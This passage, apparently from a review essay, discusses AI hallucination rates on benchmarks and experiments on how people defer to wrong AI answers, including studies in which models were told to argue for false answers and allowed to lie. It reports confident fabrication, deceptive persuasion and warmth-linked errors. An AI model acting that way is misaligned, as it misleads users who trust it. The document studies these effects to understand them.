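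o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini on a conventional leaderboard, although three-quarters of its replies are false. When gpt-5-thinking-mini gives an answer, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. With the penalty for wrong answers, a program that always replied "I don't know" would outscore both.

This is an argument about incentives, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations matter because developers build models to score well on them. The arithmetic is also a better explanation of why a model answers at all than of the answer's tone, since a grader looking for the right date could give "30 September" and "possibly 30 September" the same mark.

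Training on human preferences is a likelier source of the assured tone. People compare pairs of replies, a second program learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the model to produce replies that the program rates highly. If the people can't check the facts and prefer confident replies, the model learns to sound confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that preference training rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct.

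The evidence on this point is indirect. Kalai and colleagues reprint a 2023 result in which GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions closely before reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses human ratings, and less closely afterwards. But the result is about probabilities rather than wording, and it doesn't separate the effect of human preferences from that of whatever else the training rewarded. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference training reduces some false claims, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

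### How often current models guess

A benchmarking firm's test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, does penalise wrong answers, and charges nothing for declining to answer. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Most students couldn't yet use either Gemini model because Google had released them only to selected users, as Artificial Analysis noted in late October in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

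A hallucination rate of 59% means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% when it could have declined. This is different from the share of all questions it got wrong, which can be much lower. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest figure on the firm's benchmark page, and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 22% of all questions wrong. Dividing that by the 32% it failed to answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 69%.

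By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but about one in four of its answers was wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon. The fact that Gemini 4 Carbon gave an answer is therefore good evidence that the answer is right, however it is worded. But it left more than a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered.

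These questions are meant to be hard, so the models would probably make far fewer errors on ordinary homework. The figures also change fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy between the two results.

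### Errors in feedback on a statistics exam

A tutoring model may not need to guess, because the teacher can supply the answers. GPT-4 had the answers to the mock exam that Herklotz and colleagues audited, but 167 pieces of its feedback (6.99%) still contained errors. Most of the errors affected students who needed help. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right answers.

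The errors were also concentrated in a few places. GPT-4 made none on 13 of the 38 questions, and two repeated mistakes accounted for 64 of the 167 errors. After the exam introduced a new table partway through a set of questions, GPT-4 kept using the old one in almost half of its feedback on the next question. It also repeatedly mistook a variable recording whether a household had children for the number of children. An instructor who tried each question on the model beforehand might well have caught both mistakes.

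Some of GPT-4's mistakes were easy for students to notice. Ten students correctly interpreted a coefficient as 0.3021 euros, and GPT-4 told them they were wrong and the answer was 30 cents. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about convincingly worded explanations of the wrong concept, such as feedback that treated an ordinal variable (one with ranked categories) as if its categories had no order.

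The feedback's tone probably gave students little help in finding these errors. The researchers didn't measure how confident it sounded, but the platform instructed GPT-4 to "consistently use positive, motivating language", whatever the quality of its explanation. Even a better-calibrated model might not have given much warning, because GPT-4 often misread the question, and a model that has misread a question can still assign high confidence to its answer. The 7% is a historical figure from a 2023 version of GPT-4, but current models can also misread questions.

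### OpenAI's rule on uncertainty

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's September 2025 summary, it states that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. This agrees with the penalty scoring recommended by Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, but conflicts with the benchmarks companies use to compare their models. An instruction may not be enough to change a model's wording, since GPT-5 hardly changed when Tao and colleagues told it to hedge.

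The rule as summarised also does not specify how unsure a model should be before it hedges or declines. Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty for an error would depend on the harm it does, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. A beginner is less likely than an expert to catch a wrong answer, which is a reason to require high confidence before a tutor answers without hedging. But a tutor that declined a third of its students' questions would not be very useful to them.

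## Experiments in which the assistant was made to be wrong

Audits measure how often models are wrong, but not how a wrong answer affects the person who reads it. The questions a model gets wrong are often hard for people too, so someone who gets one wrong after consulting an assistant might have done so anyway. Experimenters can isolate the assistant's effect by controlling when it is wrong and comparing its users with people who work alone. Three teams reported such experiments in 2026. All three experiments face the objection that perhaps participants were sensible to believe the assistant, since they had reason to think that assistants are usually right and didn't know that the experimenters had rigged theirs.

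### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles that quickly bring a wrong answer to mind. Stanford's business school gives an example. The lilies on a lake double in number every day, and on day 10 they cover the whole lake. On which day did they cover half of it? The answer is day 9, because the lilies double between day 9 and day 10. Day 5 is tempting because 5 is half of 10, but on day 5 the lilies covered only 1/32 of the lake, or about 3%. A person whose assistant says "day 5" can find the mistake without special knowledge, by working backwards from day 10.

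In the first experiment, 121 people worked on the puzzles alone, and another 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. People with access to the chat opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chat solved 71.0% when the model was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't open the chat.

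The 80% overstates the harm, because some of the people who "followed" the wrong answer had probably already thought of it themselves. Suppose that people who left the chat closed did as well as people working alone. The share of puzzles solved by those who opened it and got a wrong answer, *x*, then follows from

$$0.528\,x+0.472\times 0.458=0.315$$

which gives *x* ≈ 0.19. If these people would otherwise have solved about 46% of the puzzles, the wrong advice cost them 27 percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of those who ended up wrong would have been wrong without it. The estimate would change if people tended to consult the assistant on the puzzles they found hardest.

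Although right and wrong advice were about equally common, people with access to the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles, five percentage points more than people working alone. Their average confidence rose more, from 65% to 77%, and didn't fall significantly among those who received more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour *cognitive surrender*, meaning that a person adopts an AI system's answer without evaluating it, in place of their own reasoning. By contrast, in *cognitive offloading* a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when an engineer uses a calculator. Over the three experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In another 20% of cases people rejected the advice and solved the puzzle, which they count as offloading, and in 7% people rejected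 it but still got the puzzle wrong.

These categories are based on people's results, not their thinking. Someone who read the explanation closely and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, and so does someone who had settled on "day 5" before opening the chat. The term is a reasonable name for one explanation of the results, but the experiments didn't measure whether people evaluated the answers.

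In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy on an unaided puzzle from 47% to 33%. Among people who consulted the assistant at least twice, it lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% when the advice was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. People who had the limit and good advice still did far better than unaided people who had more time.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20% in the other half, and accepted slightly more of the right advice (92% against 88%). Their decisions had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.54, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, like Learner C, and not just more suspicious, like Learner B. On the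 one puzzle they had to solve alone, 64% of them got it right, compared with 42% of the other half. They averaged 63% with the assistant, so an assistant that was wrong half the time no longer helped people once they were trying.

Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is not always irrational, and they used feedback partly to test whether people were deferring to the assistant because they believed it was accurate. If so, learning that it had been wrong should make them defer less. The test is weak because people saw few failures. They had the assistant for only six puzzles, and at the consultation rates of the first two experiments, they would have asked it about three times and received one or two wrong answers. Someone who had found assistants reliable for months could reasonably treat that as bad luck.

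The experiment also combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell which of them mattered. But if people had simply trusted the assistant less, they would have rejected more of its correct advice too, and they rejected less. More careful checking is therefore a better explanation. This suggests that many of the unpaid participants could have caught the errors but didn't make the effort. That is a poor way to learn, though not obviously foolish when a mistake has no consequences.

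### Film questions that people could decline to answer

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the pet that Asenath keeps in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. Nobody could work out the answers by reasoning. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about, so that a model trained mostly on text would be likely to invent an answer. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know", and the researchers counted both as suspending judgement.

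Some participants could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, but they never saw the model's name. In Study 1a they queried it live. In the later studies they saw one of three answers that the researchers had recorded from it, chosen at random. The three recorded answers to a question about Asenath's pet, which is a cat, were a capuchin monkey, a falcon and a dove. Anyone who saw all three would have known that at least two were wrong, but each participant saw only one.

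The five studies had 3,132 participants in total. In the rows marked "±10¢", participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for suspending judgement.

| Study | People | Stakes | Suspended judgement, no AI | Suspended judgement, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | none | 36% | 6% | – | – |
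| 1b | 310 | none | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | none | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | ±10¢ | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | none | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | ±10¢ | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | none | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | ±10¢ | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the model almost stopped saying that they didn't know, and they also gave fewer right answers. In Study 2 without stakes, access lowered the share of suspended judgements by 16 percentage points and the share of right answers by 18, and raised the share of wrong answers from 55% to 89%. So some people must have given up an answer they knew, or would have guessed correctly, for one the model had made up.

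Even the AI group's right answers may not reflect much knowledge. Two of the 18 recorded answers would count as correct under the researchers' marking scheme, which accepts "green" for a turtle in another film and "white" for the football kit. A participant who copied every answer could therefore expect to get up to 11% right, and without stakes the AI groups got between 7% and 11%.

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without stakes, those who had no AI averaged 29.6 and got 28% right, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. Those with AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. The scale doesn't strictly measure probability, but a 66-point gap is too large to be explained by how people used it.

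The stakes work like the one-point penalty for models' wrong answers, so answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Over the six questions in Study 2, people without AI would have lost about 7 cents on average, and people with AI about 38 cents. Somebody who wrote "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing. But the people with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed. They failed to suspend judgement because they trusted the model too much.

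Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that stakes would make people suspend judgement more often, and that having AI available would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three studies that tested it. In Study 2, stakes made no clear difference to suspension in either group. In Study 3, the researchers reminded people of the stakes at every question, and suspension rose by nine points without AI and six points with it. Whether the AI group's rise was smaller depends on whether it is measured in points or in proportion, since that group started so low that six points was more than a fourfold increase. Even with stakes of this size, people with AI suspended judgement far less often than people working without it.

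Stakes had a clearer effect on whether people used the model. In Study 2, participants asked for its advice on 5.4 of the six questions without stakes and 4.9 with them. In Study 3, which used constant reminders, the figures were 5.3 and 4.5. The AI groups also gave more right answers when there were stakes.

In Study 4, the advice appeared unrequested beside every question, much as an AI summary appears above search results. Without stakes, suspended judgement fell from 35% to 1%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the model, a choice that might have selected those ready to believe it. In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), Shaw said that researchers should let people decide whether to consult a live assistant, because showing them a supposed AI answer isn't the same thing.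 The difference seems to matter little for suspended judgement, since the rates were similar whether the model was live or recorded, and whether its advice came on request or automatically.

The experiments show what people do when a model is wrong about nearly everything they ask and they have no way of finding out. The studies don't measure how often current assistants mislead people about films. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, those models often answered most of them correctly, although all three got Monica's car in *Like a Cat on a Highway* wrong.

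For that reason, the design answers the objection about sensible deference less well than Marcoccia and colleagues suggest. They argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the drop in suspended judgement can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person could have known when making it. Participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the model fail, and nobody told them when it was wrong. If they had found other assistants good at film trivia, they had fair reason to expect the same of this one.

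The effect of stakes is better evidence against the objection. A person who sincerely thought the model was the best available source would have at least as much reason to consult it when errors cost money. Participants instead consulted it less, and got more questions right. Some of them apparently had doubts about the model but acted on them only when money was at stake, though a few may have felt that they should come up with paid answers themselves.

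### An assistant with a known record

To show that people defer unreasonably, an experiment has to give them evidence that the assistant is unreliable and test whether they use it. The experiments by Jones and colleagues come closest to this. In the first, 61% of students adopted GPT-4.5's fifth answer after learning that its previous four had been wrong. The rate was 80% among students whose assistant had been right twice and wrong twice, and 95% among those whose assistant had always been right.

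If an assistant is right 95% of the time, the chance that it gets four questions in a row wrong is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Even if it is right only 70% of the time on questions this hard, the chance is less than one in 100. After four errors, a student had good reason to conclude that this was more than bad luck from an ordinary assistant. The instructions had also warned that the advisor might not always be correct. And because every question had only two options, a student who thought the advisor was consistently wrong could have chosen the other option. General trust in assistants is a poor justification for the 61%, even if chance accounts for part of that figure.

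The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students but never told them which answers were right. This time the assistant's record made no difference. Students adopted its final answer 90% of the time if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong.

This result is less damning than it looks, because the researchers had removed the most obvious clue, which was how often the assistant agreed with the student. They chose each student's first four questions from those the student had answered most confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The assistant agreed with the student on two and disagreed on two, however accurate it was. An assistant that was always wrong endorsed the student's two mistakes and disputed the two right answers, so a student judging it by their own beliefs would have seen as many agreements as with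 an assistant that was always right.

Students could detect the bad assistant only from the content of its arguments, which did help them somewhat. On the first question, before the assistant had a track record, students who disagreed with it switched to its answer 88% of the time when it was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong. But resisting a false claim didn't make them trust the assistant less on later questions. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was bad. That caution was partly justified, since 45% of all the answers students gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

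The first two experiments took place at different times and ended with a question the student was unsure about. The third fixed both problems. It randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, and ended with the question each student had been most confident about and had answered correctly. Their confidence averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students discussed the questions with it, as before, and others saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

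| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line answer, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, the assistant's bad record kept most students from giving in. The 21% who still did were not significantly more than the roughly 3% the researchers expected to switch by chance. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could also be due to chance, so again the record had no detectable effect. Much as the objection predicts, these students relied on the assistant until they had evidence against it, and then mostly stopped.

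But feedback had a drawback. Of the students who had seen the assistant get four answers right, two-thirds then abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Following a source with a perfect record is reasonable, but it leaves a person exposed to the source's first mistake. Users of an assistant that is nearly always right are in this position every day.

Conversation persuaded 42% of students overall, while a one-line answer persuaded 17%. Deference to a reliable source can't explain this gap, because students who relied only on the assistant's reputation should have accepted the one-line answer about as often. The arguments persuaded students, and in the final question every argument was for something false. The comparison is imperfect, because the instructions called the one-line message a hint from an experimental AI assistant, which may have sounded less trustworthy than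 "an advisor".

The fourth experiment recruited adults online instead of undergraduates and compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start, people finally chose GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65%. Among people who disagreed with their advisor on the first question, 83% of those advised by GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a human, though they had not yet seen how accurate their advisor was. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these assistants and lose it after seeing errors, rather than starting cautiously and building trust.

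A good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisors. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisors were untrained strangers, recruited as participants themselves, who often didn't know the answers. Even when their position was correct, their explanation may have been unconvincing, and a teacher might have done better.

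In all four experiments, the researchers instructed the models to persuade people of an assigned answer and allowed them to lie. An assistant that hallucinates in ordinary use has no such instructions and may back down when a user questions it. Participants also earned nothing for being right, and in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, pay combined with feedback made a large difference. The persuasion rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for natural errors on questions people care about.

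### Whether true claims persuade more than false ones

If false claims were harder to argue for, that could partly protect people who lack feedback or expertise. Jones and colleagues tested whether they are, using questions where the truth of the claim was independent of the assistant's record. In the first experiment, they found no advantage for the truth. The model persuaded 76% of students on the final question when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance.

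The four experiments together produced 677 suitable disagreements with a model. True claims succeeded 81% of the time and false ones 71%. Most of this difference came from people who already felt sure of their answer. The researchers estimated that a true claim was about one percentage point more likely to succeed than a false one with someone who was 50% confident, and about 17 points more likely with someone who was 90% confident. The advantage was larger among confident people mainly because those who were right were harder to mislead. True claims had no such advantage in one-line answers, so the truth seems to help only when people can question the argument for a claim.

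Sometimes it helped because the model conceded. One question restated the lily puzzle with a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. When the researchers told the model to argue that the starter reached half its ten-day size on day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Overall, models conceded in 8% of conversations when they had to defend a false answer, and in only one of 1,467 when they had to defend a true one. Excluding the conversations in which the model conceded left the overall advantage for the truth just short of statistical significance, but strengthened the link with confidence. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 conceded most often.

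Human advisors had more trouble defending falsehoods than GPT-5 did. They persuaded 65% of people on the final question when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued against it. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that fell just short of significance. People used to hearing others struggle to defend a false claim may therefore expect a warning sign that is less clear with a language model.

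Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were initially more accurate on those subjects, but no better at resisting the model. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking resisted it somewhat better, a pattern also found in Shaw and Nave's pooled results. The students rated their own expertise, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about real experts. For beginners, the effect of confidence matters more, because people usually ask an assistant about things they are unsure of. When people were unsure in these experiments, a false answer was about as persuasive as a true one.

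## Experiments that change how an answer is worded

The conversations in Jones and colleagues' experiments persuaded students more often than the one-line messages did. They were also longer, sounded more like a person and contained arguments, any of which might explain the difference. To separate these explanations, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only its wording. They have tried this with an answer's fluency, conversational tone, length and apparent confidence. Most of these experiments asked people to rate an answer, and only a few asked them to choose whether to use it.

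### Eloquent and curt chatbots

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University showed people conversations with a chatbot about *The Lord of the Rings*. They varied whether the chatbot's language was fluent and whether its answers contained hallucinations. Most readers missed the errors, even though they had to pass a quiz on the subject. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

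The comparison changes both style and accuracy, so similar ratings don't necessarily mean that eloquence made up for being wrong. Suppose that a curt, accurate chatbot gets a rating of *b*, that fluent language adds *f* points, and that hallucinations subtract *h*. The eloquent but wrong chatbot then gets *b* + *f* − *h*, which equals *b* whenever *f* = *h*. Both *f* and *h* could be large, with style making up for errors that readers noticed, or both could be close to zero, with neither making much difference. Since most readers missed the errors, *h* was probably small, so *f* needn't have been large. Comparing a fluent chatbot with a curt one when both are right would give *f* directly.

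These readers had passed the quiz, so they weren't beginners, but most of them still missed the errors. That may count against the theory that beginners miss errors because they have nothing to check an answer against. But someone can pass a quiz on the books without knowing the particular facts that the chatbot got wrong. For example, a reader who knows that Frodo carries the Ring may not know who forged Aragorn's sword.

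Curt replies are usually shorter than eloquent ones and can seem unfriendly, so the study is better evidence about style in general than about processing fluency, or how easy a reply is to read. A stronger test of fluency would use clumsy replies that were as long and friendly as the fluent ones.

### Conversational manner

Researchers call the near opposite of the machine heuristic the *negative machine heuristic*. It is the rule of thumb that machines lack human intuition and are poor at subjective decisions. People who think this way have a reason to be wary of an assistant's advice, especially about something as personal as health.

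*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on whether a conversational style makes people less wary. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list, and it replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One reply stated that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who got the more conversational replies showed less of the negative machine heuristic and found the false information more credible.

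If this explanation is right, people have one less reason to doubt a chatty assistant once it stops seeming like a machine, even if their opinion of computers' accuracy hasn't changed. Sundar's slightly different explanation is that a conversational reply seems tailored to the person's question. A reply can be tailored without being chatty, so a further experiment could vary the two separately.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways of making people more sceptical. Some participants had no means of checking the reply, and some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the reply. Some of them had to press it, and nearly half of those who had a choice did so. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and the icon alone didn't lower it.

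People who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the optional button can't show that checking caused the doubt. The compulsory button is a better test because everyone who had it pressed it. But the assistant's replies were always false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A tool that made people doubt everything, as Learner B does, would have looked as good as one that helped them tell true answers from false ones. Distinguishing the two would require an assistant that also gave some true answers.

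If trust fell because the check told people that a claim had no evidence behind it, they learned something about that claim but may have been no more sceptical of the next one. That still helps, but only where a reliable check exists. A student can look up a claim about ginger more easily than they can find a mistake in the fourth line of their own proof.

The style of these replies changed while their content stayed false, but in real assistants, style and content can change together. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models researchers trained to sound warmer made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on consequential tasks.

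### Default explanations and longer ones

The readers whose AUC was about 0.6 took part in a larger set of experiments, in which Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in an answer with the probability the model assigned to it. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". In one illustration, the model assigns its answer a probability of 46%, while a reader who sees only the question and the explanation gives it 95%.

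The researchers then calculated the ECE and AUC twice, once from the model's probabilities and once from the readers' estimates. The difference in ECE is the *calibration gap*, and the difference in AUC is the *discrimination gap*. The table gives the ECE in percentage points. The "matched" columns show the results when the explanation's wording agreed with the model's probability.

| | ECE, model | ECE, readers | ECE, readers, matched | AUC, model | AUC, readers | AUC, readers, matched |
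|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

For GPT-3.5, the calibration gap was 16 points (26.4 − 10.4) and the discrimination gap was about 0.16. GPT-4o mini, the only one of the three models that answered trivia questions, had a calibration gap of 2.4 points but the largest discrimination gap, about 0.19. Readers' overall trust in its answers was roughly right, but they trusted wrong answers nearly as often as right ones.

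Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how accurate these models are. Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread the model's confidence evenly from low to high, which meant including many questions on which its confidence was low. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident because of this selection. The AUC doesn't depend on a reader's overall level of trust, so the selection can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

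The "default" explanations may also have been more one-sided than those in an ordinary chat, because the instructions told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it produces text that makes the answer look likely, much as people think better of an option after choosing it. Their instructions would have encouraged this. An assistant that works through a problem before answering might express more uncertainty.

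In a second set of experiments, 179 people read explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones had a median of 34. The third kind gave only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", without reasoning, and had a median of nine words. Readers were most confident in the long explanations and least confident in the single sentences.

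Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The readers' AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare sentences, and the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did. Both values are low partly because the researchers also varied how sure the explanations sounded, regardless of whether the answers were right.

Length and processing fluency probably affect trust in different ways. A hundred words take more effort to read than nine, so if people trusted whatever was easiest to read, they should have preferred the nine-word answer. They more likely assumed that someone with a lot to say about a question knows the answer. Steyvers and colleagues describe this as shallow processing, in which readers rely on simple cues such as length.

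Most of these readers knew little about the subjects, which included school physics and history, and they were only estimating probabilities. A student who works through an explanation line by line might find a mistake that a bare answer would hide, though the experiments offer only slight support for this. Among readers of GPT-3.5's explanations, those who expected to answer more than half the questions on a topic correctly had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

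### Saying "I am not sure"

The same 179 people saw explanations that included a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. These statements strongly affected readers' confidence for all three models. Readers of English, at least, take a plain statement of doubt into account.

Steyvers and colleagues used this to estimate what would happen if the stated confidence matched the probability the model gave its answer. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as the right wording when the probability was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that. They then discarded estimates from readers who had seen the wrong wording for that question. If the model gave an answer a probability of 46%, for example, they kept only the estimates from people who had read "I am not sure".

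The readers' estimates improved on both measures (see the "matched" columns). The discrimination gap shrank by about a third for PaLM2, half for GPT-4o mini and two-thirds for GPT-3.5. Readers of GPT-4o mini's answers were better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, which were too low.

Each person in the experiment saw some statements whose wording matched the model's confidence and some whose wording didn't. The researchers selected the matching ones afterwards, so nobody used an assistant that always matched its wording to its confidence. They also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. Averaged over all the cut-off points they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, and the ECE was 20 points instead of 15. Both are still better than the results for default explanations, which were 0.59 and 26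 points. In another experiment, 81 people read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure, and matching the wording to the models' confidence produced similar gains.

However, the simulation may underestimate what people could learn from a consistently honest assistant. A student who found over several weeks that most of the assistant's errors came after it said "not sure" would have reason to take the phrase more seriously.

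Telling a model to sound doubtful can also change what it says about the subject. On a physics question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 had chosen the correct answer, option A, their velocity. When the researchers asked for a very short explanation of why it was not sure, the model made up a reason for doubt and said the correct answer was D. The bare sentences avoid this problem because they contain no reasoning.

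Sounding very sure doesn't always win trust either. In a small student experiment reported in Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot*, 24 people rated confident answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source. But some grew suspicious when the chatbot couldn't back up its confidence, and one said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately." In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) varied expressions of uncertainty and human-like language in an experiment with 606 people, and also found that the effects were less simple than they had predicted.

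### The same words in another language

Hiding the answer is the clearest way to isolate the effect of stated confidence. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used 60 very difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They couldn't judge the answer, its length or the quality of the argument, so differences in how often they relied on each opening came from its wording.

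The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. The opening phrases came mostly from earlier replies by models, which crowd workers had sorted into weak, moderate and strong expressions of certainty. Others were plain, such as "The answer is...".

People relied on replies with strong expressions of certainty 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. These percentages partly reflect differences between the groups, because the English figure is an average over all the participants. Comparing each person's choices in their two languages avoids this problem. In that comparison, expressions of certainty and doubt had roughly the same effect in French as in English. People relied somewhat less on strong expressions of certainty in German than in English.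 In Japanese, they relied more than in English on replies that expressed either certainty or doubt.

Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" more routinely than English speakers do. If people also attach a phrase to things they are sure of, a listener learns little about their doubt from it and can reasonably discount it. Whether users can reasonably do the same with a model depends on how the model uses the phrase. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to include an expression of certainty or doubt in each answer, its answers showed the same pattern, and 59% of its Japanese expressions were weak. An assistant that hedges more in Japanese may therefore not make its users any more cautious.

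To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiplied two rates. One is the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, which they measured on multiple-choice questions. The other is how often people relied on strong wording. For GPT-4o, this gives

$$0.113\times 0.663\approx 7.5\%\ \text{in English},\qquad 0.149\times 0.789\approx 11.7\%\ \text{in Japanese}$$

Both the wording and the model's accuracy contribute to the difference. The multiplication assumes that people would rely on strong wording as often for multiple-choice questions as for geography questions. People who know something about the subject and can see the answer would probably catch some of the errors. The result also covers only strongly worded answers, which were a minority of GPT-4o's answers in Japanese.

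People rely even more on plain replies than on those that stress their certainty. This fits the suspicion some of the Aalborg participants felt, and it means an assistant can encourage overreliance without stressing its certainty. Models rarely add expressions of certainty or doubt unless asked, so students usually get plain replies. Rathi and colleagues collected GPT-4o's replies between September 2024 and February 2025, and newer models may use these expressions differently, though the way bilingual people interpret them is less likely to have changed.

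### Better ratings, same choices

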